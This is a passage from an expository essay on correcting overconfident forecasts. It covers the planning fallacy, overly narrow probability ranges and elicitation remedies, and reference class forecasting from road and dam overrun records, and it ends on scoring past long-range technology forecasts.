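A survey of Canadian taxpayers, published in 1997, suggests that reminding people how long similar tasks took them before may not help on its own. The taxpayers knew when they had posted their tax forms in earlier years but expected to be quicker this time, and they posted them about a week later than they had predicted. Buehler and colleagues suggest that people take credit for tasks that went well and blame delays on outside events, which makes an old delay seem irrelevant to the next task.

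Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) argue that people also systematically underestimate how long past events took, so forecasts based on memory repeat the error. They do not claim that this is the only cause of the planning fallacy. The taxpayers remembered correctly and were still late. Written records of finished projects avoid errors of memory, but a forecaster can still decide that the records do not apply to her.

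Breaking a task into parts leads forecasters to include work they had left out. Kruger and Evans found that this "unpacking" reduces the planning fallacy. In three experiments published in 2008, Forsyth found that people allow significantly less time for a whole task than for the sum of its parts, and that splitting up the task could reduce the error. The method takes considerable mental effort, which makes it hard to use every day.

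Adding forgotten steps makes an estimate more accurate only if the original was too short, so it would make an observer who already overestimates the time less accurate. Unpacking also does not fix the statistical problem described earlier, that adding up the medians of uncertain stages gives too short a total. Listing the parts can also be harder for a technology that does not exist than for a thesis, because nobody may know all of them yet.

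People who made a concrete plan of when, where and how to act initially gave even more optimistic predictions. But they started sooner and had fewer interruptions, and their optimistic bias shrank. It shrank because of the fewer interruptions, so planning helped by changing how the work went. Someone forecasting other people's research can't improve her forecast that way.

### How often ranges contain the answer

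Experiments on ranges mostly use questions with known numerical answers, such as the length of the Nile. Alpert and Raiffa used a method that *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) calls direct fractile assessment. A person gives a lower quartile, which they think the true answer has a 25% chance of falling below, and an upper quartile, which they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The two values form a 50% range. Asking for the 5% and 95% points instead gives a 90% range.

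According to Moore and Healy, the 90% ranges in such experiments, including Alpert and Raiffa's, contain the correct answer less than 50% of the time. Across studies, the figure is typically between about 30% and 60%.

If the width of people's ranges varies, the ranges can contain too few of the answers even when their average width is right. Suppose someone's 90% ranges alternate between half the right width and one and a half times the right width. With normally distributed errors, the narrow ones contain 59% of the answers and the wide ones 99%, so overall coverage is only 79%. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that this variation can produce some apparent overconfidence, but the main cause was that the ranges were too narrow on average for what people knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

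That agrees well with the coverage figures. A 90% range should extend 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the centre. A range that contains only half of the outcomes extends 0.674, which is 41% of the correct distance, so it needs to be 2.4 times as wide.

*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, turns this reasoning into a rule of thumb. It assumes that the average person's 50% ranges contain the true value 33% of the time. Raising this to 50% means widening each range by a factor of 1.56, which the post rounds to 1.5. Tripling the widened range then gives a 95% range. For positive quantities, such as durations, the post recommends making these adjustments on the logarithmic scale.

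The size of the correction depends heavily on the coverage figure. The table applies several possible figures to the expert's forecast, which has a median of 8 years and a 90% range of 5 to 12.8 years. It assumes that her median is right and her distribution is lognormal.

| True coverage of her 90% range | Widening factor on the log scale | Corrected 90% range (years) | Chance within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
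| 90% | 1.0 | 5 to 12.8 | 0.8% |
| 70% | 1.6 | 3.8 to 16.9 | 6% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 3.2 to 20 | 11% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.5 to 25 | 16% |
| 30% | 4.3 | 1.1 to 60 | 28% |

The 70% row matches a rule used in American defence. Brown (2019), in *Eliciting Expert Opinion in Acquisition Cost and Schedule Estimating*, traces the rule to a survey in which Capen asked 1,000 petroleum engineers for ranges around ten encyclopaedia facts, such as the area of Canada. Capen concluded that experts rarely account for more than 60% of the possible outcomes and never for more than 70%. A handbook for cost and schedule analysts therefore recommends treating an expert's range as covering 70% of the uncertainty. Because 70% was Capen's upper limit, the rule may widen ranges too little.

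Capen's engineers were also answering questions outside their field. Brown cites research showing that experts are no better than the general population at predicting outcomes in unrelated fields, so a question about the area of Canada tests how engineers construct ranges, not what they know about oil. Forecasts of real events suggest that people's ranges are too narrow outside quizzes too. Moore describes a study in which researchers asked for ranges for the returns of the S&P 500, an index of American shares. The ranges should have contained the result about 80% of the time but did so less than a third of the time. They would need to be about 3 times as wide to correct this. The experts' ranges for COVID-19 were also too narrow.

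Coverage figures also don't separate early dates from narrow ranges. The early, wide forecast in the first section's table had 93% coverage, so an analyst who checked coverage alone would not notice that it was optimistic. The optimism shows in the misses, since about 7% of outcomes fell after the range and under 1% before it.

### Changing the question

People who give a 90% range may not be 90% confident in it. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses an experiment in which people estimated how many of their 90% ranges contained the true answer. Anyone who had followed the instructions should have said nine out of ten, but the average answer was six. The essay concludes that people misunderstand the question and are about 60% confident in their ranges.

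If typical coverage is 50%, this would mean three-quarters of the gap between 90% and 50% comes from the question and a quarter from people's beliefs. The proportion is uncertain because the two figures come from different experiments, and because people might judge their record more modestly when they look back over ten answers than when they consider each one. The stated range is too narrow under either explanation. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy, because a better question can fix a misunderstanding but not a lack of knowledge.

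One simple change is to ask for each end of the range separately. Instead of giving a single 80% range, an expert gives one value that she is 90% sure is too low and another that she is 90% sure is too high. The two requests are mathematically equivalent, since both leave 10% beyond each end, but *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports Soll and Klayman's finding that people were more overconfident when they gave the single range. Soll and Klayman suggest that each separate estimate makes people search their memory again, which gives them more evidence.

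Another format lets the person choose the range first and state her confidence afterwards. The questions go in this order:

1. What is the shortest time it could realistically take?
2. What is the longest time it could realistically take?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true time lies between your shortest and longest times?

The analyst then rescales the answer to the required confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a lowest estimate of 5 years, a highest of 12.8 and a best estimate of 8, and says she is 60% confident in the range. A 60% range extends 0.84 standard deviations each way and a 90% range 1.645, so to get a 90% range the analyst widens hers by a factor of 1.95 on a logarithmic scale, which gives 3.2 to 20 years. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested question formats with experts in infectious disease and marine ecology and found that this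 format reduced overconfidence. The method relies on the stated confidence being accurate and on the analyst's assumption about the shape of the distribution beyond the stated range.

In a more demanding format, people give probabilities instead of a range. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the full range of possible outcomes into bins and asked people for the probability that each bin contained the answer. They call this the Subjective Probability Interval Estimate method, or SPIES. An expert forecasting a completion time might fill in the bins as follows.

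| Time to completion | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 years | 5% | 5% |
| 4 to 8 years | 30% | 35% |
| 8 to 12 years | 30% | 65% |
| 12 to 16 years | 15% | 80% |
| 16 to 24 years | 10% | 90% |
| 24 to 40 years | 5% | 95% |
| Later or never | 5% | 100% |

The analyst calculates the range from the expert's answers. The running total reaches 5% at 4 years and 95% at 40 years, which gives a 90% range of 4 to 40 years. It reaches 50% halfway through the 8-to-12-year bin, so the median is about 10 years. The expert never had to say what "90% sure" meant to her, and she had to consider completion after 40 years even if she would not have thought of it herself.

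SPIES significantly reduced overprecision in three experiments with known answers. Haran writes in a dissertation on the method that it sometimes eliminated the bias. These results are stronger evidence than wider ranges alone, because the experimenters could check whether the ranges contained the answers.

But the bins may influence the answers. If the expert divided her probability evenly among the seven bins above, she would put 14% on completion within 4 years and 14% on "later or never", whatever she knew about the technology. Zihlmann found that changing the default suggested by a question's design systematically shifted people's reported beliefs, even when they had proper financial incentives for accuracy. The effect appeared in a laboratory task with balls and urns, in people's confidence about their own ranking, in sports betting and in official inflation expectations. The choice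 of bins can therefore widen a forecast without adding information to it. When a date has no natural upper limit, the last boundary also has no neutral position.

Filling in a full distribution can even make people more confident. In *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2019) asked people to predict sports games or other participants' preferences, then measured their confidence with rating scales, probability estimates or real-money bets. Those who had given a belief distribution were usually more overconfident, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Hu and Simmons think the exercise reinforces what people already believe.

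The two sets of experiments measured different things, so both findings may be right. Haran and colleagues calculated ranges from the bins and checked whether those ranges contained the answer, whereas Hu and Simmons measured how sure people were of a particular prediction. An analyst might get a better 90% range by using bins, but the bins may not make the expert more cautious when she says that the technology will arrive before 2035.

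### Stretching a range and asking again

*Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision in the elicitation* (Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2023) compared three remedies. In two experiments, people answered general-knowledge questions by giving points on a cumulative distribution, which shows the probability that the true value is at or below each number. Some remedies made people reconsider their first answers, while another changed the range for them.

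The first remedy was a hypothetical bet. The expert who put 5% on a technology taking more than 12.8 years might be offered two bets with the same prize. One pays if the technology takes longer than that, and the other pays if a wheel lands on a section covering 5% of it. If she prefers to bet on the technology, she must think it has more than a 5% chance of taking longer, and she should raise her upper limit. At the right limit she would have no preference.

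The second was counterfactual argument, in which people imagine that the true value lies outside their range and explain how that could have happened. For example, an expert might realise that a shortage of one material could delay the technology for a decade. She then decides whether the explanation is plausible enough to change her range.

The third was automatic stretching, in which a multiplier is used to widen the person's initial range and the person then gives a new distribution over the wider one. Suppose a computer stretches the expert's range from 5–12.8 years to 3–20 years. She then gives her probability of completion within 3, 5, 8, 12.8 and 20 years. If she answers 5%, 15%, 50%, 80% and 95%, her new 90% range is 3–20 years. She is free to reject the wider range, for example by giving 0% to completion within 3 years if she thinks that is impossible.

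Hypothetical bets and counterfactuals were "not very effective", while stretching and re-eliciting did better. The experiments also compared the two ways of asking described in the first section, with fixed probabilities or with fixed values, which for dates are years. Stretching worked best when people gave probabilities for fixed values. Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, had examined the fixed-value method, bets and counterfactuals before the stretching experiments.

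The difference probably arises because bets and counterfactuals require the person to think of more extreme values herself, starting from her original range, and people usually adjust too little from a number they already have in mind. Stretching gives her extreme values to judge. It may also work partly through the default effect that Zihlmann found, with people treating the wider range as a hint about how uncertain they should be. If so, the size of the multiplier will influence the result even after re-elicitation, and a multiplier suited to quiz questions could be too large or too small for technology dates.

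Re-elicitation still has an advantage over applying the widening factor mechanically. The mechanical factor is the same for careful and careless experts, and it usually widens both ends of the range by the same ratio. An expert who answers again can use what she knows about each end. For instance, a physical limit might rule out completion within 3 years, but nothing comparable rules out a wait of 20.

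### Practice and feedback

Another advantage of the quiz experiments over technology forecasting is that people can learn the answers immediately. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* says that large amounts of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduce all three forms of overconfidence. Ordinary experience seldom provides such feedback. Police officers, for example, become more confident in their ability to detect lies as they gain experience, but the feedback they get is often delayed or biased.

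Experience can therefore improve an expert's estimates without improving the coverage of her ranges. Experts are more accurate than novices but also give narrower ranges, so the two groups are often similarly overprecise. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, however, the laypeople, including those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test, were more overconfident than the experts. An analyst should not assume that expertise corrects overly narrow ranges, but replacing experts with well-informed outsiders may make the problem worse.

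Brown's meta-analysis of experiments on business and engineering problems found that experts struggled to identify the true range of outcomes. Structured elicitation, training beforehand and feedback all reduced their overconfidence. *Stay calibrated* (2025), a practical guide from the Behavioural Insights Team, also describes calibration as trainable, and cites weather forecasters, bridge players and superforecasters as people who have achieved it. Weather forecasters learn their results within days and bridge players within minutes. Someone forecasting a technology ten years ahead could train on short-range questions, but that would help only if the skill carried over to long-range ones, which would take a decade to check.

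### When only the width can be checked

Trials with technology experts usually lack the known answers that let researchers check accuracy in quiz experiments. In a pilot study, Savage and colleagues (2021) briefed some forecasters on policy, economic and social factors that might shape a technology's future. Those forecasters gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Savage and colleagues propose a process in which technical experts and people who understand policy and adoption exchange judgements over several rounds.

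The result makes sense for forecasts of widespread use, which depends on regulation and demand as well as on the technology. The same briefing could be largely irrelevant to a forecast of the first laboratory demonstration. The pilot shows that briefings change the width of forecasts, but it can't establish whether the wider ranges would contain the right share of outcomes.

Working in a group can also increase the uncertainty that experts state. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* reports this for experts assessing risks to New Zealand bays, whose judgments were also more consistent. Neither result shows that the judgments were more accurate. Group members may have adopted the same mistaken view, and only outcomes could show whether the added uncertainty was warranted.

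The largest comparison of this kind, *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016), combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts forecast the 2030 costs of nuclear power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, solar power and carbon capture. Nemet and his co-authors converted all the costs to the same units. They measured the width of each forecast as the difference between its 90th and 10th percentiles, divided by its 50th, so that they could compare cheap and expensive technologies.

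Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post. This figure comes from a regression that adjusted for the technology, the expert's employer and region, and the level of public research funding each question assumed. Ranges given in person were wider for all five technologies, although for biomass electricity the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The regression coefficients in an earlier version by Nemet and colleagues correspond to ranges about 37% wider for solar power and 58% wider for nuclear.

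The remote surveys also included measures to reduce overconfidence. One online study of nuclear power showed experts a well-known figure of scientists' overly narrow ranges for the speed of light. It asked for the extreme percentiles before the middle one, then led the experts through six steps in which they imagined the true value falling outside their range. These steps closely resembled the counterfactual method that did poorly in the quiz experiments. Nemet and colleagues suggest that a trained interviewer can ask follow-up questions and push an expert beyond her first reaction.

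Nemet and colleagues also suggest that interviewed experts may have given wider ranges because of who agreed to be interviewed. Experts were not randomly assigned to interviews, and those willing to spend time on one may already have had a broader view of the uncertainty. Other differences between groups were smaller. Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than experts in private companies, mainly because of forecasts for nuclear power. Europeans gave ranges 12% narrower than Americans, mainly because of forecasts for biofuels. Nemet and colleagues advise against selecting mostly American academics just to get wider ranges, since a varied group brings in more kinds of experience.

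Whether widening the ranges by 33% is useful depends on their coverage, the share of outcomes they contain, which nobody can measure yet because the forecasts are of costs in 2030. The following figures assume that the remote experts' 10th-to-90th percentile ranges are well centred, with normal errors. If these 80% ranges actually contain 50% of outcomes, making them 33% wider raises coverage to 63%, which is still too low. If they already contain 80%, the same change raises coverage to 91% and makes good ranges too wide. An analyst cannot tell from the width of the forecasts alone which case is closer to the truth.

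The interviews widened the experts' ranges by lowering their best-case costs without raising their worst-case costs. The interviews therefore seem to have prompted people to think more about new technical possibilities than about obstacles. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, found that forecasts checked against 2019 costs had underestimated progress in almost all technologies, so extending the ranges towards lower costs was probably an improvement. If interviews affected completion dates in the same way, they would mainly add earlier dates, widening an optimistic forecast without covering the late outcomes it had missed.

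## Records of finished projects as a source of corrections

Governments and companies often record how long a project was supposed to take and how long it took. Many of these projects lasted for years, so they resemble technology development more than quizzes and student theses do. Reference class forecasting uses such records to correct a new plan.

### How the method works

A reference class is a set of finished cases similar enough to the new one for their outcomes to inform it. The analyst follows four steps:

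1. Choose the reference class.
2. Divide each project's actual duration by its planned duration.
3. Put these ratios in order to form a distribution.
4. Multiply the new plan by each ratio.

Suppose a team plans to finish a project in 5 years, and ten similar projects had the ratios in the first row below.

| Actual ÷ planned duration | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
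| New plan × ratio (years) | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 10 | 14 | 25 |

The corrected forecast has a median of 7 years and a mean of 9.25. Eight of the ten cases finish within 10 years, so a funder who wants roughly 80% certainty would allow 10 years. Only two finish within the 5 years the team planned.

With only ten cases, 80% is slightly too confident. If the new project is like the other ten, its ratio is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eleventh when all eleven are put in order. It therefore has an 8 in 11 chance, or 73%, of finishing within 10 years and a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer than 25 years.

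The method corrects both the centre and the width of the forecast. Multiplying the plan by the median ratio of 1.4 only moves the date from 5 years to 7, but multiplying it by all ten ratios also gives a range of dates, with a log spread of 0.53. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes the same two effects in statistical terms, with the best guess moving towards the average of the class and the range expanding to the range of the class. If the team had given a range as well as a date, the analyst should multiply only the central date, because the ratios already contain all the error around past plans and adding the team's range would count some of the uncertainty twice.

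The mean depends heavily on the slowest project. Without its ratio of 5.0, the mean falls from 9.25 years to 7.5, the median from 7 to 6.5, and the log spread from 0.53 to 0.36. Excluding that project as exceptionally unlucky is therefore one of the most important choices in the forecast. One case matters less in a larger sample with a thinner tail. In *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013), leaving out a tunnel that cost 164% more than planned lowers the average cost overrun only from 16.5% to 14.6%. Those two averages imply a sample of nearly 80 projects.

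### Overruns on roads and dams

Bent Flyvbjerg, who helped turn the idea into a practical planning method, has studied overruns in cost and time. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, collected records of 25 completed road projects. The Hong Kong government estimates a project's completion date when it first accepts the project in outline, when it sets aside resources for design, and when the project is ready for tender. The study could therefore compare forecasts made at different stages of the same project.

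*Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) examined dams built between 1934 and 2007, measuring the time from final approval to full commercial operation. Eight in ten finished late, and the average delay across the whole sample was 2.3 years. Schedule forecasts did not improve over the period.

The table gives overruns as percentages of the plan. The last column shows how much a planner would have to add to the plan to be 80% sure of staying within the new figure. The British road costs come from *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, except for their average, which comes from Ansar and colleagues.

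| Projects | Cost or time | Cases | Median | Mean | Added for 80% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong roads, accepted in outline | Time | up to 22 | 26% | 58% | 75% |
| Hong Kong roads, design stage | Time | up to 23 | 22% | 30% | 53% |
| Hong Kong roads, ready for tender | Time | up to 25 | 8% | 18% | 26% |
| Large dams | Time | 239 | 27% | 44% | 66% |
| Large dams | Cost | 245 | 27% | 96% | 99% |
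| Roads, for British uplifts | Cost | 172 | 15% | 20% | 32% |

An analyst cannot use cost overruns in place of schedule overruns. For dams, the median overrun was 27% for both cost and schedule, but the mean cost overrun was more than twice the mean schedule overrun because the largest cost overruns were much larger than the largest schedule overruns.

If the time ratios were lognormal, the gap between the median and the 80% figure would imply a log spread of 0.39 for roads accepted in outline, 0.18 for roads ready for tender and 0.32 for dams. These spreads are probably too small to describe the tails. They imply a mean schedule overrun of 36% for roads accepted in outline and 34% for dams, but the means in the table are 58% and 44%, so a few very late projects must account for the difference.

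The expert in the running example gave a log spread of 0.29 for a technology that does not exist yet. That is slightly narrower than the spread for large dams, a familiar kind of project whose planners already had approval and finance when they made their forecasts.

The method also assumes that the same ratios apply to short and long plans. Dams with longer planned schedules tended to have somewhat smaller proportional overruns, though the correlation was only about 0.23 in Ansar and colleagues' transformed data. One reason may be that when a plan is far too short for its project, the records show both a short plan and a large overrun. Ratios from five-year plans could therefore overcorrect a thirty-year forecast.

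### Official British uplifts

An uplift is a percentage that planners add to an estimate, so a 40% uplift on a duration is a stretch factor of 1.4. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives uplifts for British public projects, taken from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. Planners start from these values:

| Type of project | Uplift for time | Uplift for capital cost |
|---|---|---|
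| Standard buildings | 4% | 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 66% |
| Equipment and development | 54% | 200% |

The Treasury calls these "upper bounds", but they are average past overruns against estimates made at the outline business case stage, and many projects overran by more. Planners can lower the uplift if they have dealt with known causes of delay. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital with a planned construction time of 28 months starts with a 39% uplift, which gives about 39 months. Hiring experienced contractors, surveying the site and similar measures reduce the uplift to about 30%, which gives about 36 months. The Treasury wants independent verification before planners make such a reduction.

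The last category is closest to new technology, since it includes software, computer systems and "leading edge projects". But an uplift of 54% corrects only the centre of a forecast, because the width can't be calculated from a single average. An average is also a poor guide to a typical software project, because a few very late projects can raise it a lot, as they did in Bernhardsson's data.

Evidence on time overruns has taken longer to gather than evidence on cost overruns. The Department for Transport's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias* introduced cost uplifts based on full distributions in 2004, but set none for duration because the department lacked the data. The department later commissioned new research that also covers time overruns, according to its *Peer review of optimism bias research report*. Organisations without their own evidence can still use the generic percentages.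 HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* applies the 66% cost uplift to an imaginary £100 million project.

### Checking a reference class

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested their Hong Kong cost uplifts by removing one of 18 projects at a time, recalculating the uplifts from the other 17, and checking whether these would have covered the removed project's overrun. The uplift meant to cover 50% of projects covered 9 of the 18, and the uplift meant to cover 80% covered 14, or 78%. The researchers concluded that the reference class was robust.

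This test would have given almost the same result for any 18 different numbers. Each of the nine smallest overruns is below the median of the other 17, and each of the nine largest is above it, so the 50% uplift must cover exactly 9 projects. By the same reasoning, the 80% uplift must cover 13 or 14. The analysts can use the test to confirm that they calculated the uplifts correctly, but they need projects planned after they assembled the class to find out whether the uplifts work for new plans.

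### Choosing the class

Every project belongs to many classes, and the correction can differ greatly between them, which is known as the reference class problem. Under the Treasury's rules, a building project is "non-standard" if it is innovative, has mostly unique characteristics or is unusually complex. A five-year construction plan becomes 5.2 years if the planner classifies the building as standard and almost 7 if not. A planner who wants a low uplift therefore has a reason to argue that the building is standard.

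*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* recommends a class of finished projects broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for its members to be comparable. These aims conflict because each condition that makes the projects more alike also leaves fewer of them. Ansar and colleagues tried to reduce the conflict by fitting a regression to all their dams. The regression predicts a dam's overrun from characteristics such as its size and its country's income and political system.

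They applied the regression to Pakistan's Diamer-Bhasha dam, which planners expected to take ten years from 2011. It would take 14.4 years with the average overrun for all dams, and 16 years with the 60% overrun that the regression predicts. For an identical dam in the United States, the regression predicts a delay of only 0.05%. That is hard to believe, since the North American dams in the sample overran their schedules by 27% on average, and it shows that adding details about a project can make a forecast look more precise without making it more reliable.

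An analyst who cannot justify choosing one class over the others can calculate a distribution from each and combine them. The combined forecast will be wider if the distributions differ, as it was when the two versions of Sandberg's brain emulation model were combined. This works only if the analyst can name some relevant classes, which is particularly difficult for AI.

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries told Britain's National Infrastructure Commission that large official uplifts to cost estimates distort comparisons between projects, according to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017). A percentage based only on the type of project will penalise a carefully prepared plan as much as a careless one. The Treasury addresses this by reducing the uplift when risks are well managed, but that brings back the planner's own judgement, which the uplift was supposed to correct.

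### Deliberate understatement

Some plans are deliberately misleading. A city competing for national rail funding may understate a project's costs because other cities are doing the same and an honest bid would lose. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* calls this strategic misrepresentation. It argues that honest technical errors should average out near zero and shrink as methods improve, but the records show a persistent bias and no improvement over decades.

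This argument is more convincing against random error than against sincere optimism. Optimism also produces errors in one direction, and planners may fail to learn from them if a project finishes long after they have moved to other work. In the dam records, democracies were more optimistic about their schedules than autocracies, although they took no longer to build dams. Ansar and colleagues say theories of deception would explain this by politicians presenting more optimistic schedules than they believed. But the politicians may have believed those schedules, and Ansar and colleagues accept that deception and optimism are hard to separate in practice.

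An analyst can correct another plan from the same kind of promoter without knowing the cause of the error, because the past ratios include both sincere optimism and deliberate understatement. The cause matters when the analyst applies those ratios to someone with different motives. Suppose the ratio of 1.4 combines a factor of 1.2 from optimism and a factor of 1.17 from understatement. If an expert with nothing to gain from the answer says 8 years in a confidential survey, only the optimism factor applies, and the corrected forecast is 9.6 years. The full ratio would give 11.2 years.

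### Cancelled projects

A project that never finishes has no ratio of actual to planned duration, so it drops out of the reference class. The resulting distribution describes how long projects take if they finish, and assigns no probability to a project never finishing.

The curriculum project described in the first section shows how much a forecast can change when abandoned projects are counted. The team's own estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. The expert recalled that similar teams had taken seven to ten years, but that range covered only the teams that finished, and about 40% had given up. If the successful teams' times were spread evenly over that range, their median was 8.5 years, but it took 9.5 years for half of all teams to finish. Kahneman's team finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

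An analyst can include cancelled projects if someone has recorded them. Adding two cancelled projects to the ten invented ones would raise the median for the new five-year plan from 7 years to 8 and lower the chance of completion within 10 years from 80% to 67%. The forecast would also no longer have a finite mean.

The omission matters less for the Hong Kong roads, because the government rarely abandons a road after accepting it in outline. Even so, Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that badly run projects may lack records, which would make the measured overruns too small. A sample of completed projects also omits slow ones that are still under way, a problem that statisticians treat as censoring.

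### Plans made with the correction in mind

Planners may change their estimates once they know that a funder will multiply them. A team that expects a factor of 1.4 could quote 3.6 years for a project it thinks will take 5, so that the funder's corrected figure is 5. Or it could add its own reserve and quote 7 years, which the funder would turn into 9.8. In both cases the correction is wrong, because its ratios came from plans made before planners expected a correction.

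Cost records show that including a reserve in the estimate can reverse the apparent bias. The median Hong Kong road cost 13% more than its basic outline-stage estimate, which excluded any allowance for risk. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues included the allowances, they found evidence that the estimates were too high. For British railways, the Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* measures optimism against estimates without contingency, so a 20% bias does not mean that the full forecast was 20% too low. With the existing uplifts and contingencies included, costs rose by only 7% on average. The analyst therefore has to know whether the past plans included a reserve, and apply the ratios only to a new plan made in the same way.

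A generous allowance can also make a project slower or more expensive, because teams may use whatever time or money they have. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no strong evidence of this in Hong Kong, where half the projects spent less than their first budget. They still suggest splitting the reserve between contract managers, project managers and a central fund, so that nobody can spend all of it freely. A reserve of time is harder to split than a reserve of money, since everyone on a project can see a later deadline.

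Regular updating helps with both problems, because new ratios will reflect how planners respond to the correction. In 2012 a Department for Transport official told Flyvbjerg and colleagues that costs had come under control with experience and that the uplifts were now too high compared with actual results. This is one official's impression, but uplifts would be expected to become too high if planners improved or started adding their own reserves.

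### Technologies without a plan or an owner

Many inventions have no planned duration to multiply by a ratio from finished projects. An analyst could use an expert's median forecast in its place, but the ratio would then have to come from comparing past experts' medians with the dates when the technologies arrived. The ratio for a dam instead compares a construction schedule with the time one organisation took to carry it out.

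The causes of delay differ too. For non-standard buildings, HM Treasury attributes 22% of the time overrun to an inadequate business case and 13% to politics, but only 8% to the degree of innovation and 4% to technology. An invention that no one has commissioned has no business case, so it cannot be delayed by an inadequate one, but the uncertainty about whether and how it can work is probably much greater. The first difference calls for a smaller correction and the second for a larger one, and we cannot tell from the project records which effect is larger. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* acknowledges that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any of them.

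The Hong Kong records suggest that forecasts made at an earlier stage should be wider, because the log spread more than halved between acceptance in outline and readiness for tender. A technology without a design is at an earlier stage than any of those roads, so even the log spread of 0.39 for the earliest road forecasts is probably too narrow. The records do not show how much wider the technology's forecast should be.

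Project ratios are most useful when part of the work needed to complete a technology is an ordinary project. Suppose an expert expects 3 years of open-ended research, followed by 5 years to build a machine whose design and budget resemble those of earlier machines. Applying the ten ratios to the construction stage raises its mean from 5 years to 9.25, but the analyst needs other evidence to correct the 3 years of research.

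## Scored forecasts of technologies other than AI

The most direct way to test whether experts expect new technologies too early is to compare old forecasts with what happened. Researchers who have done this report success rates for long-range forecasts from 14% to 76%, largely because they defined success differently. Only some of them measured how early or late each technology arrived relative to its forecast.

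### Counting hits at a deadline

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades. About 45 of the 100 met this standard. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the highest-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the lowest.

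Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which isn't quite the same as expecting that share to come true. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed long-range forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found better evidence of their confidence in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which covers probabilities from 17% to 83%. This suggests that they put everything on the first list above 83%, and Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident.

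Overly narrow ranges may explain part of the error, but not all of it. If the forecasters gave a 90% chance of arrival by 2000, their median date was well before 2000. Widening a distribution around its median lowers that 90% towards 50% but never below it, and even lowering it to 60% takes a log spread five times as large. Only 45% of the innovations arrived by then, so either the median dates were too early or many of the innovations were never going to arrive.

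Forecasts of military technology did much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took 81 predictions for 2020 from sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted if someone in any developed country had qualified a complete system through tests, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

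That score could mean that the forecasters were too pessimistic or too confident. If they meant 2020 as a median date, only about half of the technologies should have arrived by then, so the dates were too late. If they were 90% sure of each prediction, too few arrived. The sources often attached conditions, such as sufficient progress in some line of research, which Kott and Perconti replaced with a plain statement that the technology would be available by 2020. They also did not count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them.

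Muehlhauser ran into the same problem throughout his later review, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so he could not tell whether they had chosen easy questions. Ambiguous wording also made forecasts hard to score. One from 1964 expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people, so the forecast could score as too early or too late.

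### Measuring the error in years

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) applied a stricter test to about 300 forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti, a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast duration before or after the forecast date. A ten-year forecast had to come true between years 7 and 13. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

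The same forecasts can score well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a set of technologies has arrival times with a log spread of 1, and 76% arrive by a stated deadline. The median arrival is then at about half the allotted time, and only 20% arrive within 30% of the deadline, early or late. These forecasts would score 76% by Kott and Perconti's method and 20% on the stricter test.

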